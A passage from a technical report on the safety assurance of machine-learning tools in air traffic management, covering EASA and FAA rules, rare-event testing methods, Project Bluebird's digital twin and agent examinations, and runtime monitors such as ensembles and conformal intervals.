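Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The flexibility of the model family, d, is the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way. For 200,000 landings and δ = 5%, the gap is at most 17 percentage points if d is 1,000, and 83 points if d is 100,000. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, and suggests bounds from the testing phase instead, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Both kinds of bound apply to the average error on data from the same distribution, so they give little assurance about rare situations.

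### Binding rules, guidance and proposals

As of late 2026, binding rules govern how air traffic service providers in the EU change their systems, but the detailed expectations for machine learning are still guidance or proposals.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Safety assessment of changes to air traffic systems | Binding |
| Regulations (EU) 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | Approval of air traffic equipment and of the organisations that design or make it | Binding |
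| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, for assistance and human-AI teaming | Guidance since 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Proposal; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal |
| EASA's second proposal | Use of those specifications in individual areas of aviation | Planned |
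| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development process for aviation products that contain AI | Draft industry standard |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Principles and planned work | Policy plan, not binding |

Regulation 2017/373 applies to any change to a provider's functional system, which includes people and procedures as well as hardware and software. An air traffic services provider must assess the safety of the change and allow for uncertainty in that assessment. According to EASA, the competent authority then approves the change as a whole. Organisations that supply only a supporting service, such as communications or surveillance, must carry out a safety support assessment showing that the service will behave as specified, and only as specified, in the specified conditions. The two regulations of 2023 add requirements for certification or declarations covering the equipment itself.

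EASA's worked example of such an assessment covers COAST, an aircraft spacing method from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management. EUROCONTROL identified three hazards: wake turbulence encounters, mid-air collisions and runway collisions. It then set nine safety criteria on the principle that the new method must be at least as safe as the old one. For example, the probability per approach of an imminent breach of radar separation must be no higher than when controllers space aircraft by fixed distances. This assessment is generic, and each provider must make its own for its airport.

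Most of the nine criteria limit an average probability per approach, so a tool could pass by making ordinary approaches slightly safer while making unusual ones more dangerous. The first criterion is stricter because it applies to each pair of aircraft and to any headwind in which the method is used. Coverage functions, explained in the section on conservative fallbacks, can extend this kind of check to other groups of cases.

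Software assurance levels for air traffic systems run from 1, the strictest, to 4, according to how serious a failure would be. Under the concept paper, EASA will initially accept supervised models only at levels 3 and 4, and unsupervised models only at level 4, because experience is limited and methods for meeting the hardest objectives do not yet exist. Models must also stay fixed after approval. Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning, so most of the conflict-resolution agents in the previous section would fall outside it.

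Issue 02 also sorts systems by how much they do themselves. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person who can always intervene, and Level 3 systems act with a remote supervisor or no supervisor. EASA's worked example classifies the COAST spacing tool as Level 1. The requirements on the human role are covered in the discussion of handing tasks back to controllers.

Another of EASA's worked examples shows how far practice can lag behind the objectives. EUROCONTROL built a model to predict climb and descent rates for its flow management system, and replayed traffic from three days in 2020 to measure the improvement. But the model's robustness "remains to be investigated", including its response to an unknown airport or aircraft type. If the model failed, the older calculation would take over.

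EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. Until EASA adopts a final version, developers cannot treat it as settled.

NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, would be a step towards binding rules. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems include data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. For aviation products, the Act leaves most of these requirements to aviation law instead of applying them directly. A planned second proposal is meant to connect the notice's specifications to the rules for each area of aviation, including air traffic management.

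Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Kaakai and colleagues developed their account of the operational design domain (ODD) as part of this work, and industry members have tried it on time-based separation of arrivals. Such a standard is not binding by itself, but it becomes important once regulators accept it as a way to meet their requirements.

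The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. It relies on existing safety rules and industry standards and has no detailed objectives like EASA's. For tools such as SMART, the FAA's position is unusual because it both runs the air traffic service and regulates aviation. Its internal rules require a safety risk assessment for changes to the air traffic system, and a separate office oversees the service.

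### Conditions that nobody listed

An ODD contains only the parameters that somebody thought of, so developers can complete every step above and still overlook a condition that later causes problems. Kaakai and colleagues largely accept this objection, writing that monitoring may not detect novelties in operation because engineers would have made the relevant feature a parameter if they had known to watch it.

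Regulators do not claim that a list of operating conditions can be complete. EASA asks for robustness in all foreseeable conditions and has experts check whether the parameters and their ranges are correct. It also expects developers to record data in service, look for drift and reassess safety as events occur. Kaakai and colleagues add that engineers should study outliers from operations and use them to widen or correct the ODD. Such monitoring and revision help when an unexpected condition recurs, but the system will not have been designed for its first occurrence.

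Developers can reduce the problem by basing conditions on effects instead of causes. They would not have listed a badly configured router in Arkansas as a parameter of an arrival-spacing tool. But the ODD above requires radar positions at most 5 seconds old, so if the November 2026 outage had interrupted radar signals at this airport, the tool would have been outside its ODD whatever the cause. Limits on missing data, disagreement between sensors or the number of aircraft on one approach work in the same way. Kaakai and colleagues apply a similar idea to outputs, so that a system can reject a result outside the permitted range even if the input looks normal.

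The hardest case is an unforeseen condition that leaves every input within its limits but shifts the output by a plausible amount, such as placing a spacing marker half a mile too close. Range checks will not catch this. EASA treats the remaining uncertainty as a risk that the rest of the system has to reduce, and keeps learned models out of the most critical functions for now. Under that approach, a provider has to show that the service would remain safe if the marker were wrong, even if the provider cannot identify what would cause the error.

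## Finding and testing rare situations before deployment

To show that a service stays safe when a spacing marker is misplaced, a provider has to test it in situations that might cause that error. Test engineers look for such situations in incident reports, discussions with controllers and recorded traffic. Most are too rare to supply enough cases for a statistical test, so engineers also have to simulate them.

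### Where test cases come from

Incident reports are useful because real accidents often involve combinations of faults that nobody would think of. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A single controller in Zurich was working two positions. Technicians had switched off the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines for maintenance. When the controller noticed the conflict, he told one crew to descend while their on-board collision avoidance system was issuing a command to climb.

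Engineers testing a conflict-resolution tool could rebuild the traffic from an accident report in a simulator and then vary it. With ten timings of the instruction, ten winds and the eight possible combinations of three faults, one accident would yield 800 test cases. However, reports cover only what somebody noticed, so there would probably be no report if a tool placed a marker half a mile too close and no incident followed.

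Hazard analysis starts from the tool instead of a past event. Controllers, engineers and safety specialists go through each input and output and ask what would happen if it were missing, late or wrong. For the spacing tool described earlier, asking what happens if the runway status is late identifies the case where the runway closes at 14:02 but the system doesn't receive the update until 14:05. Controllers also know which procedures people actually follow on a busy evening. The resulting list depends on who took part, and it gives little information about how often each hazard occurs.

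Engineers can search recorded traffic for events they can describe, such as a transponder set to 7700 or an aircraft that climbs again two miles from the runway. To find events that nobody has described, they can rank flights by how unusual each one is.

### How an autoencoder flags unusual flights

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the original. Olive, Grignard and colleagues, in *Detecting Controllers’ Actions in Past Mode S Data by Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection*, applied one to 3,536 flights from Paris Orly to Toulouse in 2017. They proceeded as follows:

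1. They removed isolated wrong values from each track and cut out the part before the aircraft entered the airspace around Toulouse airport, about 20 minutes of flight.
2. They reduced this part to 150 evenly spaced points and kept only the direction of travel at each point, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each flight thus became a list s of 150 numbers.
3. The first half of the network, the encoder, compressed the list to 64 numbers, y = g(W·s + b). The second half, the decoder, expanded them to 150 again, ŝ = g(W′·y + b′). W, b, W′ and b′ are adjustable, and g is a function that keeps every result between 0 and 1.
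4. Training adjusted these numbers to make the average squared difference between s and ŝ small over all the flights. In the code that Olive and colleagues published, this takes 2,000 rounds.
5. They calculated a reconstruction error for each flight and looked at the flights with the highest errors:

e = √( Σ (sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² )

Nobody has to label any flight as normal or unusual. The method exploits the same averaging that makes prediction models poor at rare situations. With only 64 numbers to work with, the network learns to restore the common shapes, because they make up most of the total error, and restores the others badly. Suppose that it is wrong by 0.01 at every point of an ordinary flight. The reconstruction error is then about 0.12. If another flight contains a loop, and the network is wrong by 0.3 at 20 of its points, the error is about 1.35, or 11 times as large. (These numbers are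 invented.)

The highest errors mostly came from storms and other disruptions. On 28 June, a flight made two loops on its final approach while a thunderstorm interrupted traffic at Toulouse. On 27 August, another had to hold because the airport was changing the direction of landing. Somewhat lower errors usually corresponded to routine work by controllers, such as a turn that placed one arrival behind two others. The team worked out these explanations from weather reports, satellite images, local news and the surrounding traffic. They had no radio recordings to confirm them and deliberately chose flights they could explain, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often a high error marks a real event.

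In *Detection and identification of significant events in historical aircraft trajectory data*, Olive and Basora (2019) extended the method to a sector controlled from Bordeaux. They grouped 14,461 flights from seven months into nine flows, trained an autoencoder for each flow, and selected the ten flights with the highest errors in each. Of these 90 flights, 13 came from two stormy evenings, 20 June and 8 July. If the 90 had been spread evenly over the seven months, about one would have fallen on those two days. In a third dataset, which covered landings at Zurich, the method picked out an aircraft that needed three attempts to land and another that flew six holding patterns.

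They also used the errors to look for conflicts that controllers had resolved. They took the flights with moderately high errors and kept the pairs that had passed within 10 nautical miles and 1,500 feet of each other. In one example, two aircraft would apparently have met where their routes crossed if neither had turned five minutes earlier. Test engineers could run a conflict detector on the traffic from before the turn and check whether it raises an alert.

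The method has large blind spots. In the Bordeaux data, 26.4% of the flights did not fit any flow, and the autoencoders scored only those that did, so they may have missed some of the strangest flights. Because the input was only the direction of travel, a crew who lost radio contact or cabin pressure but stayed on their route would have looked ordinary. Olive and Basora also point out that an unusual flight is not necessarily dangerous, and that they cannot measure the method's accuracy without labels. A safety expert has to look at each result, which limits how far down the ranking anyone can go when the most unusual 1% of an archive of 20 million flights is 200,000 flights.

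### Why recorded traffic alone cannot suffice

Suppose that a model has handled n independent cases of a situation without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Showing that a model fails in fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases without a failure. If the model fails once, about 4,700 cases are needed, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

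If the situation arises once in 10,000 flights, finding 3,000 cases would take about 30 million flights. Project Bluebird's archive has grown by about two million flights a year, so collecting that many at the same rate would take 15 years. The 20 million flights already in the archive would contain about 2,000 cases, enough to show a failure rate below 1.5 in 1,000 if the model handled every one correctly. Once developers have used those cases to correct the model, they need new ones to test it.

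The cases also have to be independent, but storms in particular produce them in clusters. Suppose that the 3,000 cases come from 150 storms with 20 flights each, and that the outcomes of flights in the same storm have a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. This leaves the equivalent of about 450 independent cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.7%.

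More years of data also would not help engineers test a tool that recommends a turn, because the records show only what happened after the controller's own decision.

### Three ways to simulate rare failures

Simulation lets engineers produce a rare situation on demand. If they simply make it more common, however, the failure rate in the simulator will be far higher than in reality. Importance sampling corrects for this with weights:

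estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

N is the number of simulated flights, and F(x) is 1 if flight x ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of such a flight in reality and q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose one flight in 10,000 loses radio contact, and engineers simulate 10,000 flights and give half of them a radio failure. Each flight with a radio failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If ten of these flights end in a breach of the separation minimum, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one breach in five million flights. Without importance sampling, engineers would need to simulate about 50 million flights to see ten such breaches.

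This estimate covers only the breaches that follow a radio failure. The 5,000 ordinary flights in the same simulation had no breach, but by the 3/n rule their breach rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the estimate. Engineers need a separate and much larger test for those flights. The estimate is also proportional to p, so if radio failures are three times as common as assumed, the breaches that follow them are too.

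Engineers have long used importance sampling to estimate how many mid-air collisions airborne collision avoidance systems would fail to prevent. They simulate many more close encounters than occur in real traffic, then weight the results to correct for the difference. In 2016, Kim and Kochenderfer at Stanford University improved the choice of the sampling distribution, q, with the cross-entropy method. This method simulates a batch of encounters, selects those that come closest to a collision, and shifts the next batch towards them.

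Multilevel splitting suits failures that develop gradually. Engineers divide the path to a failure into stages, for example two aircraft at the same level coming within 20, 15, 10 and finally 5 nautical miles. They simulate 1,000 runs and save the traffic situation in each run that reaches 20 miles. If 100 runs do, the probability of the first stage is about 0.1. They then start 1,000 new runs from copies of those 100 situations, with new random winds and pilot delays, and count how many reach 15 miles. If each of the four stages has a probability of 0.1, the probability of a breach is

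0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

The whole procedure takes 4,000 runs. The same number of ordinary runs would most likely contain no breach. In the ideal case, ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision, but the saving is smaller in practice because runs copied from the same situation resemble each other.

Researchers at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, led by Henk Blom, used multilevel splitting in the 2000s to estimate the collision risk in "free flight", a proposed system in which crews keep their own aircraft separated from others. The method relies on defining stages that lead up to a failure, so it is less useful for errors that happen in a single step, such as a speech recogniser getting a callsign wrong.

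Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail, without estimating how often it fails. A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, measurement errors and slow pilots. It receives a large reward for causing a failure and loses some of that reward for each unlikely disturbance. In effect, it searches for the sequence x₁, x₂, … that solves

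maximise Σ log p(x_t), provided that the sequence ends in a failure

Suppose one breach requires a very late pilot response with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while another requires five separate disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each, or 1 in 100,000 together. The search favors the more likely breach, which developers would normally want to correct first.

Ritchie Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues presented adaptive stress testing in 2015 and tested it on a prototype of ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system for airliners. The method found more near mid-air collisions than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur. In several of them, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilots were still reacting to the system's advice. A later version searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the existing system did not, a useful comparison when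 replacing an older system. In 2020 another team, including Lee and Kochenderfer, applied the method to the trajectory predictor in a flight management system, the on-board computer that plans an aircraft's route.

All these applications concern airborne equipment or a future way of operating. The methods should transfer to learned tools for controllers, since they only require a simulator that engineers can control, but that simulator would also have to reproduce how pilots and controllers respond. If adaptive stress testing finds no failure, the search may have been too short or covered the wrong situations.

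### Project Bluebird's digital twin

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system, built from that system's data and compared with it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that Project Bluebird built for the London Area Control Centre. It reproduces the centre's 32 sectors, which supervisors combine into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. The twin updates aircraft positions about every six seconds, as the radar does.

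Users choose one or more sectors to simulate, and aircraft outside them follow their recorded tracks. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the trajectory predictor replaces its recorded track, and a person or an AI agent controls the aircraft with the instructions used in the real centre, such as headings, levels and speeds. The recorded tracks give the agent realistic traffic at the sector boundary. But the recorded aircraft in other sectors cannot react to what the agent does, so an aircraft handed over at an unusual level may fly into traffic that real controllers would have moved.

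Several of the twin's features help with testing under uncertainty. The agent sees a wind forecast but not the wind that affects the aircraft. A simulated pilot carries out instructions after a delay, and users can make the pilot misunderstand them. The climb and descent performance of each aircraft varies at random, within limits set by the equations of flight. According to Keane and colleagues, the twin randomly sets an aircraft's performance when it creates the aircraft. Copies made halfway through a climb would therefore all continue in much the same way, so the developers would have to change this to use multilevel splitting.

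Pepper and colleagues compared predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s with a week of real traffic from July 2019. The mean error was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for the standard BADA model. These are substantial improvements, but the week falls within the three months covered by the training data, so flights from another season or year would be a harder test.

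Keane and colleagues also checked whether the twin reproduces the spread of real descents. For the time a 737-800 takes to reach the bottom of its descent, the cumulative curves for simulated and real flights differ by at most 16 percentage points, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 32 seconds. There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable difference. Rare failures often depend on the slowest or fastest few flights, and the overall distributions can match closely even if the twin simulates those few badly. Keane and colleagues write that operational use would require stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes and measures of extreme as well as average errors.

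The twin can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 3,000 half-hour test cases would take 30 hours to run, while recording them might take 15 years. Writing 3,000 cases that differ in relevant ways is harder than running them.

The project's language-model scenario generator is meant to help with that. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) explains how it represents a sector in a form a language model can handle. A program converts the routes into a graph with points 20 nautical miles apart. Jets move one point per time step, and slower turboprops move one point every two steps. Two aircraft interact if they occupy the same point at once or swap places. The program can therefore simulate any proposed scenario and count the interactions.

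Placing 30 aircraft at random on this grid produced 28 interacting pairs on average. When asked for no interactions, the language models of summer 2025 produced between zero and about 21 pairs. Producing an exact number of interactions, between one and five among ten aircraft, is more useful for safety tests but was much harder. Most of the models did little better than random placement, though the strongest did well and newer ones may do better. The models could also make an existing scenario more difficult. In one example, a controller could have solved a conflict by stopping a climb at 28,000 feet, until Gemini 2.5 Pro added a fifth aircraft that blocked that level.

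Gould and colleagues left holding patterns and unexpected events to future work. Even with those added, testers could use generated scenarios to find failures, but not to estimate how often an agent would fail in service. Estimating that rate by importance sampling requires knowing how probable each scenario is both in reality and in the test, and nobody knows either probability for a scenario a language model wrote.

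### Agents in a trainee controllers' examination

Most studies of conflict-resolution agents evaluate them by counting breaches of separation in simplified airspace. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) instead gave two agents an adapted version of the examination that trainee controllers take at NATS. The trials took place in January and August 2025.

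Trainees take this examination after a five-month basic course based on British regulations. They practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway and then take final exercises they have not seen before. The researchers recreated both sets in the digital twin. Agent developers could use the practice exercises freely, while the final ones stayed hidden. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers agreed to test safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors, and to leave out radio communication and human factors.

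Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched each exercise, graded every skill on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then considered the three reports together and gave an overall grade for each skill. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every skill.

To check that the grades were reliable, the researchers asked at least seven instructors to score the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.64, indicating reasonable but far from perfect agreement. The instructors were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees. The researchers also took the instructions real trainees had given in their runs and replayed them in the twin. In the three examination exercises, the twin's aircraft were on average within 0.3 nautical miles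 and 40 feet of where the college's own simulator had placed them.

Neither agent had learned from data. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that adjusts each aircraft's planned route and levels. The project is also developing reinforcement learning agents, but they did not take part.

| Agent and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
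|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved a great deal after its developers acted on the assessor's comments, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. The published description suggests that both rounds of testing used the same three exercises. If so, some of the improvement may not carry over to others. Keane and colleagues report that the college has 12 versions of the examination, so it should be possible to test Hawk on unused ones.

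The safety grades are the most interesting result because they reflect faults that an automatic count of separation breaches would have missed. The assessor's comments on both agents record no loss of separation. But the college teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and the assessor found six occasions on which Hawk had not done this, as well as one unsafe instruction.

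Three exercises without a breach are very weak statistical evidence, since the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance of a breach per exercise. Expert assessment is particularly valuable for rare situations because an instructor who looks at an agent's method can notice that it relies on pilots responding promptly or the radio working, even if neither fails during the exercise.

The examination does not appear to have included emergencies. The list of skills has no entry for emergencies or radio failure, and it explicitly excludes aircraft without a working transponder. The closest entry is for reacting to situations that could become unsafe. Keane and colleagues mention that the college's exercise files can contain events such as a radio failure, but Carvell and colleagues report no such events, and the exercises are confidential. Pepper and colleagues also leave radio failures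 and unauthorised aircraft in the airspace to future work. The results therefore concern routine control at the level of a trainee after five months, although the safety standard accounts for some possible failures.

### Shadow-mode trials

In a shadow-mode trial, a system receives live operational data and produces its usual outputs, but controllers don't see them. Engineers record the outputs and compare them with what happened. They can find problems that would not appear in a simulator or cleaned archive data, such as late messages, missing fields and an outdated runway status.

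Shadow mode is a very clean test of a prediction tool because controllers do not see its output. A go-around alert, for example, cannot cause the go-around it predicts. The same applies to arrival times, sector loads and transcripts of radio calls.

A tool that gives advice is harder to assess. Suppose that at 10:02 an agent would have turned an aircraft left, but the real controller stopped its climb instead. After that, the real traffic no longer matches the agent's plan. Engineers can give the agent the real traffic picture again at each radar update, but this tests many single decisions and never a whole sequence. They can also simulate the traffic from 10:02 with the agent's turn, but the rest of the test is then no longer based on what really happened. With either method, disagreement with the controller does not prove that the agent was wrong, so an experienced controller has to judge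 the more serious differences.

Keane and colleagues write that Project Bluebird aims to carry out the world's first live shadow trial of a whole sector. When they wrote, the project had recently gained access to live data but was still developing the means to use them. They say the software should compare live data with the archived version of the same period, warn users when data arrive late, and alert the agents when traffic is outside the conditions for which the twin's predictions are reliable. Messages between the twin and an agent should take less than one radar cycle, or about six seconds. Wind data will be less accurate than in earlier tests because live operation has to rely on forecasts instead of later reconstructions.

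The 3/n rule also limits shadow trials. With two million flights a year, a six-month trial would include about 100 cases of a situation that occurs once in 10,000 flights. Even if the system handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3%. A trial of this length is useful for finding faults in common conditions and measuring how often unusual ones arise, but it cannot replace the simulated cases.

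### Does a simulator contain only what its makers thought of?

Simulators can leave out the situations that most need testing, as Project Bluebird's digital twin shows. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at 220 knots "or greater" as an instruction to fly at exactly 220. Controllers use holding and unusual instructions most when something has gone wrong, so the twin is least complete for non-nominal situations. Better search methods do not help, because importance sampling, multilevel splitting and adaptive stress testing all miss events that have zero probability in the simulator.

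There are few real emergencies to check simulated ones against, which is also a problem for synthetic training data. A simulated crew may respond more calmly and predictably than a real one, and tests would then underestimate the risk.

The objection is weaker for combinations of faults. A simulator's makers may have thought of 20 separate faults without considering how they interact. Those faults form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than a hazard analysis meeting could discuss. Automated search can try them and find failures that surprise the simulator's makers, as it did with ACAS X. Simulating effects instead of causes also makes the number of combinations more manageable. No air traffic simulator would have included the router in Arkansas that led to the ground stop of November 2026, but a simulator can easily interrupt radar and radio in 17 centres at once.

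Engineers need evidence from outside the simulator to find effects that nobody has imagined. Anomaly searches and shadow trials can supply it because they use real traffic, which is not limited to what a programmer wrote. Engineers can then simulate each new type of event, with variations.

Engineers can also estimate how much they are still missing. Suppose that they sort the unusual events from a shadow trial into types. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, gives the chance that the next event will be of a type not seen before:

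chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events)

If a trial has recorded 400 unusual events and eight types have occurred only once, about 2% of future unusual events will be of a type not yet recorded. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that the events are independent. It also leaves out anything the anomaly search fails to flag, such as a crew that smells smoke but continues on its planned route.

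## Recognising unfamiliar situations during live operation

Tests before deployment never cover every type of event, so the service also has to recognise unfamiliar situations as they occur. It does this with a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the service can rely on a model's input or output. The table lists the main kinds of monitor. The next two sections cover what the service does after an alarm.

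| Monitor | Input | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | ODD parameters, such as wind, aircraft type and age of the radar data | Compares them with the permitted ranges and combinations | Inside or outside the ODD |
| Distance or density measure | The model's input, or numbers from inside the model | Measures how far the case is from the training data, or how thinly the data cover that region | A score, with an alarm beyond a threshold |
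| Ensemble disagreement | Predictions of several models for the same case | Measures how much they differ | A score, with an alarm beyond a threshold |
| Conformal interval | The prediction, and the model's errors on earlier cases | Finds a margin that would have covered a chosen share of those errors | An interval, with an alarm if it is too wide |
| Output rule | The model's output, sometimes with independent measurements | Compares it with physical limits or recent outputs | Accept or reject |

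Most research on these monitors uses camera images. The air traffic results in this section concern altitude constraints, arrival demand, flight delays and controllers' workload. The other results come from pictures of runways and everyday objects, aircraft taxiing, pedestrians and road vehicles. They show how the methods behave, but their error rates would not apply in a control room.

### Fixed limits on inputs and outputs

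For the arrival-spacing tool described earlier, a range check would test every parameter of the ODD before each prediction. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them one by one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, see this as an advantage for certification. They add that such a check usually needs data the model doesn't receive. In their example, the model finds the runway in a camera image, while the range check uses the aircraft's position and attitude. Torens et al. have flight-tested a monitor of this kind for an air taxi's landing camera.

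Range checks are also useful before deployment. Dario and colleagues applied theirs to a public set of 12,212 training images and found that only 64% were inside the ODD.

An output rule rejects results that cannot be right. For example, it would reject a prediction that an aircraft 20 nautical miles from the runway will land in two minutes, because the aircraft would have to average 600 knots. A speech recogniser's output is suspect if no aircraft on the frequency has the callsign it gives.

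Rules can also cover a period of time. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu monitored a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a runway. One rule raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and does not fall to 8 degrees within about ten seconds. Shorter deviations don't matter because the steering corrects them. After an alarm, a switch can replace the network's output with that of a simpler method.

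Setting the limits is harder than writing the rules. He and colleagues started the aircraft from many positions and headings and recorded its largest distance from the centreline in each run. Almost every run exceeded a limit of 30 feet, and about half exceeded 40 feet. No run exceeded a large enough limit, but the aircraft could then leave the runway without triggering an alarm.

### Distance and density measures

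The Mahalanobis distance can detect unusual combinations of common values, because it takes account of how the values normally vary together:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of input values, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how each pair varies together.

Suppose the inputs are the headwind at the runway and the headwind at 2,000 feet, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, it is 8.9. When both inputs follow a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary cases have a distance above 3.0. A monitor with that threshold would accept strong wind at both heights but flag the opposite deviations. It might therefore catch the unit error in the earlier example, where a headwind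 of 25 metres per second was entered as 25 knots.

The formula assumes that the data form a single cloud around the average. At an airport that lands aircraft in both directions, the average position of arrivals may be over the terminal, where no aircraft flies, and the formula would treat it as the most typical position. Developers can avoid this by measuring the distance to the nearest of several clusters, or to the nearest training examples.

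With inputs such as images, developers usually compress the data first. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, used a variational autoencoder, a relative of the network that searched past traffic for unusual flights. It turns each input into κ numbers z₁, z₂, … that approximately follow a standard normal distribution over the training data. The monitor's confidence score is

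conf(z) = ( Π e^(−zᵢ²/2) )^(1/κ)

In a test on a prototype that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, the score roughly matched how common each scene was in the training data and flagged some unusual scenes.

The exponent 1/κ makes the score an average over all the components, which can hide a single unusual one. With 32 components, a typical ordinary input scores about 0.61. If one component is four standard deviations from its average, which should happen about once in 16,000 times, the score falls to about 0.48, but about 4% of ordinary inputs score even lower. A flight that is unusual in only one respect may therefore not stand out.

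### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task on slightly different data. The models should give similar answers where there are many training examples, but may differ where there are few.

De Falco and Karaarslan (2024), in *Probabilistic Constraints Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification in Trajectory Based Operations (TBO)*, tested the idea on real European flights at EUROCONTROL. Neighbouring control centres agree on the levels at which flights should pass from one to the other, but controllers do not always apply these constraints. The model predicts the probability that they will. De Falco and Karaarslan had nearly ten million examples from 2023 and trained 50 models, each on a different random sample of the training set. Together, the models were right 82% of the time.

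If pᵢ is the probability from model i, p̄ the average over all N models, and H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), then

knowledge uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/N) · Σ H(pᵢ)

H is largest when p is 0.5. If all 50 models give a probability of 0.5, the knowledge uncertainty is zero because their predictions are identical. If 25 models give 0.95 and the other 25 give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the knowledge uncertainty is 0.49. In the second case, the models have learned different things, and more data might resolve the disagreement.

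In 10,000 test cases, the knowledge uncertainty stayed near zero for correct predictions and was barely higher for wrong ones, so it would have been a poor warning of those errors. De Falco and Karaarslan note that the test cases came from the same distribution as the training data. They expect higher values for unfamiliar inputs but have not yet tested this.

The values might not always rise. The inputs include the aircraft type, route, level and time, but not the weather, so on a stormy day the 50 models would receive the same inputs as on a clear one and would agree on the clear-day answer. The models also consist of decision trees, whose output changes little beyond the range of the training data, so they can agree even when an input is far outside that range.

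The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 50 probabilities rises in step with the knowledge uncertainty. A tool could show that gap instead, which would be easier for users to understand.

### Conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin around its next prediction. Developers set aside n flights that the model did not train on and calculate the error sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| for each. The interval for a new flight is

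C(x) = [ f(x) − q, f(x) + q ]

where q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, α is the accepted rate of misses, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 999 flights and α = 10%, q is the 900th smallest error. If that is 75 seconds and the predicted landing time is 14:20:00, the interval runs from 14:18:45 to 14:21:15.

The method works with any model, even a poor one, provided that the new flight is exchangeable with the 999 earlier ones, meaning that the order of the flights carries no information. The new flight's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked together, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q.

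The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all flights, so it can hold even if the intervals miss every non-nominal arrival. Suppose that one arrival in 1,000 is non-nominal and its landing time is always outside the interval. If the intervals cover 90.1% of ordinary arrivals, they still cover 90.0% of all arrivals.

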